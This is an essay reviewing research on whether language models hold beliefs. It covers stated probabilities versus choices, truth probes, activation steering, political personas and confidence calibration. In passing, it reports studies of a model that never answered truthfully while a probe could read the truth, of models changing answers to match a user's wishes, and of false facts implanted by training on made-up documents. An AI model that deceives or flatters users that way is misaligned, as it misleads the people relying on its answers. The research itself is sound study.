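Smolin and Wilder treat every answer, including a stated probability, as an imperfect measurement of a hidden number z between 0 and 1, which they interpret as the model's degree of belief. If the model has a coherent belief, the value of z inferred from some of its answers should predict the others.

The test used 500 cases from each of three domains. In the medical domain, the model reads a patient's profile and judges whether the patient has chronic kidney disease. In the social domain, it reads part of a game of Werewolf, in which players try to work out which of them is secretly a werewolf. In the scientific domain, it reads a description of a social science experiment and predicts which of two conditions produced the higher average result. Each case concerns a single yes-or-no fact, and the model answers 16 prompts about it.

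| Kind of prompt | Number | Example from kidney screening |
|---|---|---|
| Report of likelihood | 3 | State a probability, choose from "very unlikely" to "very likely", or pick a range |
| Plain decision | 1 | Should this patient have a screening test? |
| Decision with a threshold | 4 | Screen if the probability of disease is at least 10% |
| Bet | 4 | Gain 9 points if the patient has the disease, lose 1 point if not |
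| Decision with costs | 4 | Missing a case costs 9 times as much as a needless test |

The last three examples describe the same decision, because in each, acting is worthwhile when the probability is at least 10%. If a model treats them differently, the difference comes from the wording.

The main test has four steps:

1. Use most of the cases to estimate how each kind of answer depends on z.
2. For a new case, infer z from the three reports of likelihood.
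3. Predict the 13 decisions from z and compare the predictions with what the model chose.
4. Repeat the test in the other direction, using the decisions to predict the reports.

Without a further restriction, this would be too easy, because a single number with enough digits can encode any list of answers. Smolin and Wilder therefore require the chance of acting to rise with z along a simple curve. When they test whether predictions carry over to new settings, they use one rule for every decision that implies a threshold τ:

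logit P(act) = α + β[logit(z) − logit(τ)].

The logit of a probability x is the logarithm of its odds, log(x / (1 − x)). The value of β measures how closely the model's choices follow its belief, and α measures any general tendency to act or hold back.

Suppose z is 0.6, τ is 1/3 and α is 0. The odds for z are 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, which is 3 times the odds for τ, 0.5. The odds of acting are then 3 to the power of β. If β is 1, they are 3 to 1, and the model acts 75% of the time. If β is 4, they are 81 to 1, and it acts about 99% of the time. If β is 0, it acts half the time, whatever the value of z.

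### What the number predicted

Smolin and Wilder tested nine models, from the small Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra. They measured concordance, or how often the predictions put two cases in the right order when the model's answers to them differed. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect prediction 1. The most capable models scored between 0.8 and 0.95, and the predictions explained 60–90% of the variation in their answers (R²). Weak models scored much lower. They were more likely to act when z was higher, but the relationship was slight and noisy. Adding a second hidden number or allowing more flexible curves hardly improved the predictions, so one number seems to capture most of what a model's answers to a case have in common.

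The rule also predicted choices in wordings and domains it had not been fitted to. Smolin and Wilder fitted it to two of the three wordings, such as thresholds and costs, and used it to predict choices in the third, such as bets. They did the same with domains, fitting the rule to two and predicting choices in the remaining one. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked cases almost perfectly and explained roughly 60–80% of the variation, even when both the wording and the domain were new. Accuracy fell much further for weaker models. These results are strong evidence that the rule does more than summarize the answers used to fit it.

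A model's stated probability was a good measure of z. For the best models, that one answer gave over 90% of the predictive performance of all the other answers combined. So when a strong model gives a factual claim a probability of 80%, that figure may help predict its choices, whether or not 80% of such claims are true.

The results also show how a model can seem to contradict itself while acting on a single belief. Suppose it gives an event a 60% chance but declines a bet that would gain 2 points if the event happens and lose 1 if it doesn't. The bet is worth 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.8 points on average, so declining looks inconsistent. Weaker models often needed a higher z to accept a bet than to act on an equivalent threshold, but under both wordings they chose to bet or act more often as z rose. Such a model might dislike risk, or might translate the same belief into choices differently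 when a prompt mentions betting. The differences between wordings largely disappeared in the strongest model.

Smolin and Wilder acknowledge that a sceptic can accept all these results and still deny that the model believes anything. Every prompt about a patient contains the same profile, so a simple risk calculator could pass the kidney test by turning age and medical history into a score and comparing it with a threshold. We would have no more reason to attribute a belief to that calculator than to Block's lookup table. The comparison is less convincing because a language model passes such tests on very different subjects and works from ordinary prose, but the test can't settle whether predictable behaviour is enough for belief.

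### What changes when the model reasons first

Smolin and Wilder also tested whether a belief belongs to the trained network or to a particular conversation. They had two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, reason about the same case five times without asking for a number. They then made five copies of the conversation after each piece of reasoning and asked every copy for a probability. Copies that shared the same reasoning agreed more closely than copies that didn't, and differences in reasoning typically explained about half of the variation in the probabilities for a case.

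In a larger version, the researchers sampled 20 pieces of reasoning per case and put all 16 prompts to the model after each one. Answers that followed the same piece of reasoning usually predicted each other better than answers that followed different pieces, but the latter still had some predictive value. Training apparently gives all the conversations a similar starting point, from which each can then move away. This fits Chalmers's proposal that views belong to conversations, provided that conversations with the same network can have similar views because of their shared training.

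The copies agree partly because they can all read the same reasoning. Their shared view is still real, since a person who has worked through a problem on paper also relies on the notes. But if the model reasons its way to "yes" on the cannabis question in one conversation and makes a related choice in another, a mismatch may only mean that it reasoned differently the second time. It is fairer to compare a statement and a choice that follow the same reasoning.

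### When statements and choices come apart

Earlier experiments found much larger mismatches. Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, asked seven models from 2024 and 2025 to estimate the probabilities of future events. They then showed each model the odds on a prediction market and told it to bet in line with its beliefs. No model sided with its own estimate in more than 79% of its bets, and several bet against their estimates more often than not. Six of the seven always chose the right side when they bet on a fair coin, so most of them understood the task.

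The market price reflects what other forecasters think, so it may have led the models to revise their estimates, but that can't easily explain a bet on the opposite side. If a model puts an event at 70% and the market puts it at 20%, the model might reasonably lower its estimate to 40%, and "yes" would still be the better bet. Betting on "no" makes sense only if the model's estimate falls below the market's. The models also tended to choose the same side under two different payoff rules, so their bets were not random, and something other than the stated probability seems to have guided them.

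Pal and colleagues found smaller mismatches when they told models to use a search tool if unsure of an answer. Models searched more when their confidence was low, but often only slightly more. Better-calibrated models, whose stated confidence more closely matched how often they were right, were not much more consistent in their actions.

*Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) separately measured two of the ways a model's choice can go wrong. In one case, a student has not yet passed any university courses. Offering unnecessary support carries a penalty of 100, and failing to help a student who then drops out carries a penalty of 1,000, so support is worthwhile if the chance of dropping out is at least 100/1,100, or about 9%. If a model estimates that chance at 60% but withholds support, it has misapplied the penalties. If its estimate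 instead falls from 60% to 5% once it sees the penalties, the stakes have changed its belief, although the evidence is the same. The six small models in the study made both kinds of error.

Yamin and colleagues then trained each model on examples that paired its own earlier probability with the action that followed from it. The examples left out the students' actual results, so the models learned how to act on a belief without learning which beliefs were correct. The models became substantially more consistent, and in many situations the improvement extended to subjects and wordings not used in training. A developer could therefore train a model to match its choices to its statements. The model's views would then affect its behaviour, unlike a view it had only been trained to recite, so their origin in training would be a weaker reason to dismiss them.

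Reasoning before acting can also narrow the gap between a model's beliefs and its actions. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, had gpt-oss-20b navigate a small grid with walls, a key and a locked door. In three of its failures, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its path and moved into the wall anyway. The researchers estimated the model's beliefs about its situation from its activations, and inferred from its moves how much it valued each position. They then calculated how much value each move lost compared with the best available move, given those beliefs. The average loss was 0.467 when the model had to act immediately and 0.268 after it had reasoned, even though its location had become harder to read from the activations. Reasoning seems to have helped the model use what it already represented. The exact losses are doubtful,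 because the inferred values predicted only 45% of new moves after reasoning and 29% before it, while guessing among four directions would get 25%. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) also reports a gap between beliefs and actions in strategic games, including for beliefs the models had stated.

### Moore's paradox

The philosopher G. E. Moore noticed that nobody can sensibly assert "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is", although both halves may be true. The usual explanation is that people who assert something imply that they believe it, so the speaker denies in the second half what the first half implied. A model that grasps this knows something about how assertions relate to beliefs.

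In *Assertion and Belief*, Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models on 200 sentences of this form, all spoken by an imaginary woman called Robin. Overall, the models, like people, judged that these sentences made less sense than ordinary ones but more than flat contradictions. Paraphrasing didn't make the sentences more acceptable. When Robin was reading the first half aloud from a worksheet, and so wasn't asserting it, acceptance rose by an average of 40 percentage points when the models answered without reasoning and 53 points when they used it. For an ordinary sentence in the same setting, it rose by only 15 and 6 points, respectively.

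The researchers then checked whether these judgements came from thinking about what Robin believed. They described Robin's evidence and beliefs in 12 situations and asked each model what she might say in each one. Separately, they gave the model a sentence and asked which situations she might be in. In one situation, Robin has good evidence that a glass walkway is safe, but fear keeps her from believing it. Most models predicted she would say that it isn't safe, and ruled out "It is safe, but I don't believe that". But when given that sentence, many of the same models judged this situation likely. With reasoning switched on, models made this kind of error in 27–58% of the situations where they ruled out her saying the sentence, depending on the model family.

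Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models had learned the paradox as a fact about sentences rather than a requirement on speakers. In their written reasoning, the models usually rejected the sentence by citing a rule about assertion, and some nearly always mentioned Moore by name. That reasoning may not show how they reached their answers, but the mismatch between their two sets of answers doesn't depend on it. All the questions were about Robin, so the study can't show whether a model's own "I think cannabis should be legal" commits it to anything. It does show that a model can describe belief and assertion correctly without consistently applying the connection between them.

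### What a matching test for opinions would need

Smolin and Wilder's cases all involve yes-or-no questions of fact, such as whether a patient is ill. Most of their decision prompts also give the model a goal or a payoff, so the model only has to supply the belief. A model with an opinion on cannabis law would have to supply the values too. Passing the test on kidney disease is therefore little evidence that a model has moral or political opinions.

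The closest political equivalent gives a discouraging but unclear result. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (Barmettler, 2026) compared models' answers to a Swiss policy questionnaire with their votes on 48 real referendums. On the questionnaire, the main models agreed with the left-wing Social Democrats 4 percentage points more than with The Centre, a centrist party. On the referendums, they agreed with The Centre 22 points more than with the Social Democrats. A model's position on the questionnaire also failed to predict its political direction on the referendums (rank correlation −0.25), but with only eight models this correlation is almost uninformative.

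The change in direction may have causes other than a gap between opinion and action. Grok voted no on 45 of the 48 proposals and Mistral on 40, and both rejected progressive and conservative proposals at similar rates. Left-wing parties recommended change more often, so a model that tends to vote against change will look less left-wing on a ballot. The questionnaire offered four answers and the ballot two, and some models may have memorized the real results. A voter can also support a principle but reject a particular bill. Barmettler compared general political positions across different issues, so the comparison doesn't show whether a model's opinion on one issue predicts its vote on that issue.

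Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, offer a way to infer values from choices that have no correct answer. Their models chose, for example, between two drugs that scored low, medium or high on efficacy, adherence, safety and durability. For each attribute f, let d be drug A's level minus drug B's. The rule

logit P(choose A) = β₀ + Σ β_f d_f

gives each attribute a weight, β_f, which the researchers estimated from earlier choices. The rule matched 80% of new choices, so the models' priorities were fairly systematic. But the attribute that a model named as most important matched the one that the rule picked out only 61% of the time. Some of this disagreement may be the rule's fault, since it also got a fifth of the choices wrong.

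An investigator could combine this method with Smolin and Wilder's. Instead of asking one question about cannabis, the investigator would present many bills and state each one's effects on arrests, tax revenue, teenage use and road accidents. Otherwise, two models with the same values could disagree about a bill because one expected it to cause more accidents. The investigator would ask for the model's opinion of some bills and use others in tasks, such as choosing which bill to recommend to a committee. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) uses economists' terms for this contrast between stated preferences, which people report, and revealed preferences, which are inferred from their choices. The prompts should not tell the model which effects matter most or how good a bill has to be to deserve support, because the test is meant to measure those values.

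The weights inferred from the model's stated opinions should then predict its choices on bills and tasks that the investigator held back, and weights inferred from its choices should predict its stated opinions about them. The weights should also predict better than simpler explanations, such as that the model is following a developer's rule or guessing what the user wants. Another simple explanation, that the model dislikes change, is easy to test. Half of the bills could legalise cannabis where it is banned, and the other half could ban it where it is legal. A model that favours legal cannabis would support the first half and oppose the second, while a model that dislikes change would oppose them all.

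## Looking for beliefs in the model's internal states

A model might choose between cannabis bills exactly as a supporter of legalisation would and still have no internal state that means "cannabis should be legal", because many narrow rules could together produce the same choices. Representationalists would then deny that it has the belief. To look for such a state, investigators have to record the model's activations, which outsiders can do only if the developer has published the weights.

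### How a probe finds a truth direction

A probe never sees the text of a statement. It receives only the activations that the statement produces, and has to work out from them whether the statement is true. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained theirs in four steps:

1. They collected statements with known answers, such as "The city of Paris is in France", half of them true and half false.
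2. They ran each statement through a model and recorded the activations at one layer for the final token, where attention has gathered information from the whole sentence. In Llama 3.1 8B, this gives a list of 4,096 numbers.
3. They subtracted the average list and adjusted a set of weights, w, until the probe gave high probabilities to true statements and low ones to false statements.
4. They tested the probe on statements it had not been trained on.

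If h is the list of activations after the subtraction, the probe's formula is

P(true) = 1 / (1 + e^(−w·h)),

where w·h means multiplying each activation by its weight and adding up the results. Suppose there were only two activations, with weights of 2 and −1. A statement with activations of 0.8 and 0.1 would score 2 × 0.8 − 0.1 = 1.5, which the formula turns into 82%. A statement with −0.5 and 0.4 would score −1.4, or 20%. The 82% is the probe's estimate, and it needn't match any degree of belief that the model has.

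Researchers call the weights w a truth direction. If each statement is a point in a space with 4,096 dimensions, w is an arrow that points from the false statements towards the true ones. Researchers usually evaluate a probe by its AUROC, the chance that it scores a random true statement above a random false one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, a perfect probe gets 1, and a probe that ranks every false statement above every true one gets 0.

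*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) offers one explanation of why a system trained to predict text would develop such a direction. True statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones, so telling them apart helps to predict what comes next. A very small model trained on text with this pattern first memorised individual facts and only later separated true statements from false ones along a line.

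### Early probes and the problem of negation

In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell reported high accuracy with supervised probes, which learn from statements that people have labelled true or false. A year earlier, Collin Burns and colleagues had proposed an unsupervised method. It pairs each statement with its negation and looks for a way to score them so that their probabilities of being true add up to 1. Nobody has to know which of the two is true, so the method could in principle be used on questions that people can't answer.

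Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, found that both methods failed to generalise in very basic ways. Azaria and Mitchell's statements included "Paris is the capital of France" but nothing like "Paris is not the capital of France". When Levinstein and Herrmann negated a set of common facts, the supervised probes' accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60% (guessing would get 50%), even when the probes had been trained on other negated sentences. The unsupervised probes were also unreliable on negated claims.

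A probe that had learned only whether "Paris" and "France" belong together would classify every plain statement correctly and every negated one incorrectly.

### Four criteria for a belief-like state

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) set out four criteria for the kind of representation a probe should detect. A representation can meet each criterion to a greater or lesser degree.

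The accuracy criterion requires the representation to be right about things the model can be expected to know, because true beliefs are supposed to help explain why the model performs well. Azaria and Mitchell's probes met this criterion on their own data, but that alone proves little. On a list of settled facts, the true statements are also the ones that are easy to verify online and accepted by most Westerners, so a probe may have learned to detect either of those properties instead of truth.

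Coherence requires the representation to respect logic and meaning. If it marks "the cup is to the right of the dog" as true, it should also mark "the dog is to the left of the cup" as true and the negation of either claim as false. It should also be consistent for combinations of claims, such as two facts joined by "and". Burns and colleagues built part of this requirement into their method, but what most Westerners believe is also roughly coherent, so their probe could have found a representation of those beliefs instead.

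A representation is uniform if the same decoding method works for every subject. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark's well-known truth probes sometimes failed this test. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) reports that probes trained on "larger than" claims about numbers judged "smaller than" claims correctly only 7% of the time in a model with 13 billion weights and 55% of the time in one with 70 billion.

The last criterion is use, meaning that the model must draw on the representation, in a role appropriate to belief, when it works out what to write. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes a model that never answered truthfully in trials involving a "rival". A probe could recover the truth perfectly from the model's activations, but adding small amounts of the truth direction produced no truthful answers in 1,000 trials.

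Use matters most because a state can meet the other three criteria without affecting anything the model does. A doctor may have accurate, consistent and well-organised records of every patient's allergies, but if she never looks at them, they don't explain what she prescribes. Accuracy also can't be used to test for opinions. Herrmann and Levinstein would leave claims such as "humans have free will" out of a test set because there is no agreed answer to check them against, and there is no agreed answer on whether cannabis should be legal either.

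### What later probes can read

Negation is no longer a general obstacle to probing for truth. Poulis and colleagues trained probes at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B on plain statements about cities, then tested them on negated ones. From layer 4 to layer 10, the probes scored close to 1 on plain statements and close to 0 on negated ones. In the middle layers, probes trained the same way handled both. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) credits Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler with showing that truth is represented along two directions, one of which depends on whether the sentence contains a "not". Poulis and colleagues found that the negation-dependent direction fades in later layers, so it may be an intermediate step in working out whether the statement is true.

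Recent probes also detect more than wording. *How High Is 0.6?* compared Marks and Tegmark's probes with classifiers given only the words. After training on comparisons of numbers, the probes were right about translations from Spanish 97% of the time, compared with 49% for the word classifier. *Social Priors* (2026) took one truth direction from Qwen3-32B and applied it unchanged inside 15 models, where it scored between 0.94 and 1.00 on new statements. But when the threshold was strict enough to accept only 1% of false statements, it typically accepted half of the true ones.

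*Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) found that the probabilities it measured rarely satisfied the laws of probability exactly, but that modest adjustments were usually enough to make them coherent. People's degrees of belief aren't perfectly coherent either, so this is a reasonable result for a belief-like state.

A probe for belief should also classify a false statement as true when the model believes it. *Believe It or Not* (2025) reports that when researchers implanted false facts in models, by prompting or by training on made-up documents, standard truth probes classified most of these false facts as true. This suggests that the probes track what a model has accepted, not just what is true. But probes designed to find a difference could still distinguish most of the implanted facts from genuine knowledge, except for the most plausible ones.

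The evidence for uniformity is the weakest. Poulis and colleagues' probes failed on statements that required the model to keep count. A probe trained on lists of two cities scored 0.57 on lists of five, although a probe trained on the longer lists scored 0.82. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) reports more success across subjects. In Llama 3.3 70B, a probe trained on any one of five kinds of statement worked well on the others: definitions, empirical facts, logic, facts within fiction, and widely shared ethical judgements. The ethical result is encouraging for probing opinions, though it covers only judgements that hardly anyone disputes.

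The same probes scored only about 0.55 when the model changed its answer, whether correct or incorrect, to match the user's. A probe trained on plain facts could therefore fail to detect that the model said "yes" on cannabis only because the user wanted it to. A probe trained on every kind of example at once worked on all of them, including sycophantic answers. So a general truth direction exists, but researchers may need examples of each kind to find it.

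### Why changing a state is better evidence than reading it

Researchers test whether a model uses an internal state by changing its activations and seeing how the output changes. In steering, they add a multiple of a direction to the activations, for example to push the model's representation of a statement towards "true" or "false". In activation patching, they replace activations in one run with those from another run or a related model. If the model relies on the state, its answers should change in a way that fits the state's supposed meaning. A probe's accuracy can't show this reliance, because probing doesn't change the activations.

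*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) gives a clear example of information that a model has but doesn't use. In six base models, probes perfectly separated true from false negated statements, such as ones saying that a city is not in a certain country. Some of those models' answers often didn't reflect this distinction. Laubrock's scores imply that the base version of OLMo 2 leaned more towards "True" for a true statement than for a false one in about 71% of pairs, and the base version of Apertus did so in only 27%, which is worse than guessing. After the models were trained on examples of good replies, the figures rose to 99% and 100%.

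Probes trained on plain statements suggest what went wrong. They misclassified negated statements in the two base models, as they would if the direction they had found encoded whether the city and country belong together. After the further training, the probes classified the negated statements correctly. Laubrock didn't check whether the base models' answers followed this direction on individual statements.

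Laubrock then copied activations from the trained models into the base models, halfway through the layers and only at the positions after the statement. This raised the figure from 67% to 99% for OLMo 2 and from 27% to 100% for Apertus on a subset of the statements. The activations at those positions clearly affect the answer, but patching copies all the information there, including any about how to reply, so it doesn't isolate truth. Pushing the activations along the truth direction alone also moved the trained models' answers the right way, and by more than pushing them in other directions did. It had no such effect in the base models. Laubrock treats this as a consistency check, not an independent test. For simple geographical claims, the trained models therefore meet the criteria of accuracy and use, and they handle the one form of coherence on which the early probes failed.

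Ying and colleagues' steering results are less encouraging. They asked Llama 3.1 8B 1,024 factual questions and measured the odds it assigned to the right answer over a similar wrong one. Steering along directions specific to one subject raised these odds by about 5% on average, while steering along the general truth direction lowered them by about 7%. So the direction that best met the uniformity criterion failed the use criterion, and only the subject-specific directions met it, with small effects. The general direction may have done badly because it also captured sycophancy, which was irrelevant to these questions.

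A change in the output can have other causes, so these experiments need controls. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that Marks and Tegmark pushed statements both from true to false and from false to true, which makes the result harder to explain as general disruption. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) compares the effect on the right answer with the effect on random words. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) shows how a result could mislead without such a comparison. The models it tested represented which of two things causes the other and could pick the right option from A and B, but they often answered a yes-or-no question wrongly. In one model, adding an average direction corrected 8 of 42 wrong answers (19%), but scrambling the activations corrected 31%, because it made the model more likely to say "Yes".

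Even a well-controlled effect may show only that researchers have found a way to make the model write "True". *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) argues that the model's later computation must also use the altered value according to its supposed meaning. In Herrmann and Levinstein's example, a user who is about to go out in the rain asks whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. If researchers push the model's state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false, the model should recommend the newspaper, which would give some protection. That recommendation would be much better evidence of a belief than a change in the model's answer to "Do umbrellas keep people dry?"

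### Probing opinions under political personas

In *Persona Perspectives* (November 2026), Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee tested probes on political disputes as well as settled facts. They compiled 9,192 uncontroversial statements based on Wikipedia articles and 8,000 first-person actions, such as lying to a supervisor about being sick. They trained truth probes on most of the statements and morality probes on most of the actions, and kept the rest for testing. They then gave Llama 3.1 8B contested claims on subjects such as climate change and election fraud, and contested actions involving issues such as abortion and gun ownership. In some runs they told the model to respond as a liberal Democrat, and in others as a conservative Republican. They used the same probes in every run, so any change in the readings had to come from the model's activations.

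The probe readings changed with the persona. Without a persona, the main truth probe gave an 86% probability of being true to the typical claim that liberals endorse. This rose to 98% under the liberal persona and fell well below 50% under the conservative one. The morality probes' readings changed even more clearly. For actions that conservatives endorse, the median probability of "acceptable" was 3% to 21% under the liberal persona and 67% to 97% under the conservative one, depending on the type of probe. Seven other models showed broadly similar effects, with some exceptions.

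Under both personas, nearly all the probes remained about as accurate on uncontroversial items (Wikipedia facts and everyday morality) as they were without a persona. Under the conservative persona, the probes also still classified many conservative factual claims as untrue. This matched the model's answers, since it rarely denied climate change even in that role.

In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) found much less movement when Llama 3.3 70B played historical figures such as Darwin. They tested claims that the figure would have accepted but that are now known to be false, such as that a luminiferous aether transmits light. On a scale where 0 is the average reading for false statements and 1 the average for true ones, training the model on 300 examples of a character's answers raised the readings for these claims by only 0.05. When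 challenged, the model defended the claims 14% of the time. A more intensive form of character training raised the readings by 0.12, and the model then defended the claims 62% of the time. A model therefore seems able to play a role without adopting the character's beliefs, at least about settled facts, though with enough training it can begin to adopt them.

The two studies' results may differ because a contested claim is easier to move than a settled one. They may also differ because Sturgeon and colleagues read the activations at the end of the statement, while Kozlowski and colleagues read them just before the reply, when the model may already be preparing what the persona will say. In a related analysis of how concepts such as "liberal" and "good" line up, Kozlowski and colleagues averaged the activations over the whole prompt. The differences between personas were then about half as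 large but followed almost the same pattern, so preparation for the reply could explain some of the effect, but probably not all of it.

The moral readings changed with the persona, as the answers did, so it is hard to maintain that the network has a single opinion on these questions whichever role it plays. If only the answers had changed, the simplest explanation would have been that the model has one view and can act out another. The readings are consistent with each persona having its own views, in which case the liberal lean without a political persona might be the default Assistant's. But they are also consistent with a model that has no opinions and represents what the current character would call true or acceptable. The probes can't distinguish between these two possibilities, since both predict that the readings will follow the persona.

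Kozlowski and colleagues intervened by pushing the model along one pair of opposites, such as soft and hard, while it judged a word on another pair, such as good and bad. The side effects on the second pair matched the current persona's way of relating the two pairs (a correlation of 0.59 for the liberal and 0.74 for the conservative) better than the opposite persona's (0.44 and 0.57). So the personas' different arrangements of concepts affect the model's judgements. But this experiment tested word associations, and the researchers didn't alter the truth or morality readings to see whether the model's political judgements depended on them.

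For cannabis, an investigator could start with a factual belief that bears on the opinion. The investigator would ask the model which of several bills to recommend, while pushing its internal state for "a legal market would raise tax revenue" towards false. If the model's support for legalisation rests partly on revenue, its support for bills whose main benefit is revenue should weaken, while its judgement of bills about arrests should stay much the same. The investigator could then push the moral reading, and repeat both tests with the Assistant and with a persona. The opinion would be more likely to belong to the network if the same state guided the recommendations in every role, and to the role if each role relied on a different state.

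## Testing whether a model can tell when it is likely to be wrong

A model may believe that a legal cannabis market would raise tax revenue and still be unable to tell how likely that belief is to be wrong. The simplest test of metacognition is to ask a model many questions with known answers, record its confidence in each answer, and check whether its confident answers are right more often. Smolin and Wilder found that a strong model's stated probabilities predict its choices, but this doesn't show that the model can tell when it is likely to be wrong, because its choices could also follow inaccurate probabilities.

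### Four ways to obtain a model's confidence

The easiest method is to ask the model for its confidence as a percentage, but models use few of the possible numbers. According to the survey of metacognition by Liu and colleagues, *Rescaling confidence* (2026) found that over 75% of the figures models gave on a scale from 0 to 100 fell on three values. A scale from 0 to 20 produced more informative ratings. Some models also give nearly the same figure whatever the question. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), which tested models on guessing authors' ages, DeepSeek V4's confidence averaged 88 out of 100 and varied little. Across the six models, the confidence figure was a much better predictor of which model had given it than of whether the answer was right.

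An investigator can instead read the probability that the model gave to the tokens of its answer, if the developer releases it. This probability depends on wording, so a model that is certain who the first US president was may still split its probability between "Washington" and "George Washington". *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) avoided this problem by labelling each answer option with a letter. Another problem arises when the model reasons before answering, because its reasoning has usually settled the answer before the model writes it. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) found that models that reasoned first tended to give their final answers with near certainty.

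Checking how often a model gives the same answer when asked a question repeatedly doesn't require access to its probabilities. But a model that has learned a popular misconception will repeat it every time, and a model asked to name any river in France could give a different correct answer on every run.

Finally, the investigator can let the model decline to answer and see when it does. This shows whether confidence affects behaviour, but the results also depend on how willing the model is to decline. Some of the models Ackerman tested were reluctant to hand a question to a teammate even when that teammate had answered every earlier question correctly.

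### Calibration and discrimination

To measure calibration, the match between confidence and accuracy, researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence, often ten of them, and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of its answers that are right. If bin b holds n_b of the N answers, the expected calibration error is

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|.

Discrimination is the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Researchers usually measure it with AUROC, the score they also use for truth probes. Here AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. The table shows three imaginary models that each answer 70 of 100 questions correctly.

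| Confidence | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 70% every time | 0 | 0.50 |
| 95% on every right answer, 60% on every wrong one | 0.215 | 1.00 |
| 90% on 60 answers, of which 54 are right; 40% on the other 40, of which 16 are right | 0 | 0.79 |

The model that always gives 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help a user decide which answers to check. The model that gives 95% to every right answer and 60% to every wrong one is badly calibrated, but its confidence shows which answers are wrong. Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, uses a similar pair to argue that ECE alone can favour the less useful model. Poor calibration is also easier to fix than a failure to separate right answers from wrong ones. Anyone with a record of the second model's answers could read 95% as "right" and 60% as "wrong", but relabelling the first model's 70% would still give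 every answer the same label.

### Correcting for how hard the task is

AUROC has a weakness of its own, which is that it rises when the task gets easier. Psychologists who study human metacognition deal with this using signal detection theory. Their method applies to tasks with two possible answers, such as judging whether a sentence comes from speech or from writing. The theory treats the judge's evidence about each sentence as a number that varies in a bell curve around one average for speech and another for writing. The distance between the two averages, in standard deviations, is

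d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate).

The hit rate is the share of written sentences that the judge calls written, and the false-alarm rate is the share of spoken sentences that the judge calls written. The function z converts each share into standard deviations, and d′ is z of the hit rate minus z of the false-alarm rate. A judge with a hit rate of 84% and a false-alarm rate of 16% has a d′ of about 1 − (−1), or 2.

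An ideal judge, whose confidence reflects all the evidence and who doesn't lean towards either answer, would have an AUROC of about 0.66 with a d′ of 1 and about 0.90 with a d′ of 3, even though its self-monitoring is perfect in both cases. To remove the effect of the task, researchers calculate meta-d′, the d′ that an ideal judge would need to produce the observed confidence ratings, and divide it by the real d′. The result, called the M-ratio, is 1 when confidence uses all the information behind the answers and lower when some of that information has been lost.

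In *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, Servajean and Servajean (2026) gave GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Mistral Medium three such tasks: telling positive sentences from negative ones, speech from writing, and complete sentences from ones missing a "the". The M-ratios ranged from about 0.65 to 0.90, so every model's confidence was informative but none was ideal. AUROC mostly followed how easy the task was (its rank correlation with d′ was 0.9). DeepSeek on the first task had a higher AUROC than Mistral on the second, but a lower M-ratio.

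The M-ratio doesn't suit open questions, which have no pair of answers to tell apart. Cacioli at first applied it to trivia questions, then withdrew the results because the calculation pushes the ratio towards 1 whatever the model does. The program that marked the answers had also rejected many correct ones for being wordy, including 53% of one model's correct answers. The corrected version, from July 2026, measures how much knowing a model's confidence reduces the uncertainty about whether its answer is right. For four small models on trivia, the reduction was 15% to 30%. The survey by Liu and colleagues is out of date on this point because it still reports the earlier results, including a claim that AUROC and the M-ratio rank models in opposite orders.

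### The early findings

Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic tested base models with up to 52 billion weights. When multiple-choice options were labeled with letters, the probabilities the largest model gave its answers closely matched how often those answers were right. Replacing one option with "none of the above" made both accuracy and calibration worse.

They then had models propose an answer and judge whether it was true. The probability of "True", or P(True), separated right answers from wrong ones, and did so better on short questions when the model also saw several of its other attempts. The researchers also trained models, using 30 attempts at each trivia question, to predict from the question alone whether they would answer correctly. They called this prediction P(IK), for "I know". Its AUROC was 0.86 on new trivia questions but only 0.61 on a test of completing stories. The prediction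 also changed with new information. When asked which state's rodeo hall of fame dated from 2013, the model put its chance of knowing at 18%. This rose to 78% when the researchers added an encyclopedia article about Idaho's rodeo hall of fame.

A year later, OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) found that the base version of GPT-4 was highly calibrated on a set of exam questions and that post-training made its calibration significantly worse. The report compares the model only before and after post-training as a whole, so it does not establish the common view that preference tuning caused the decline.

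### The evidence in 2025 and 2026

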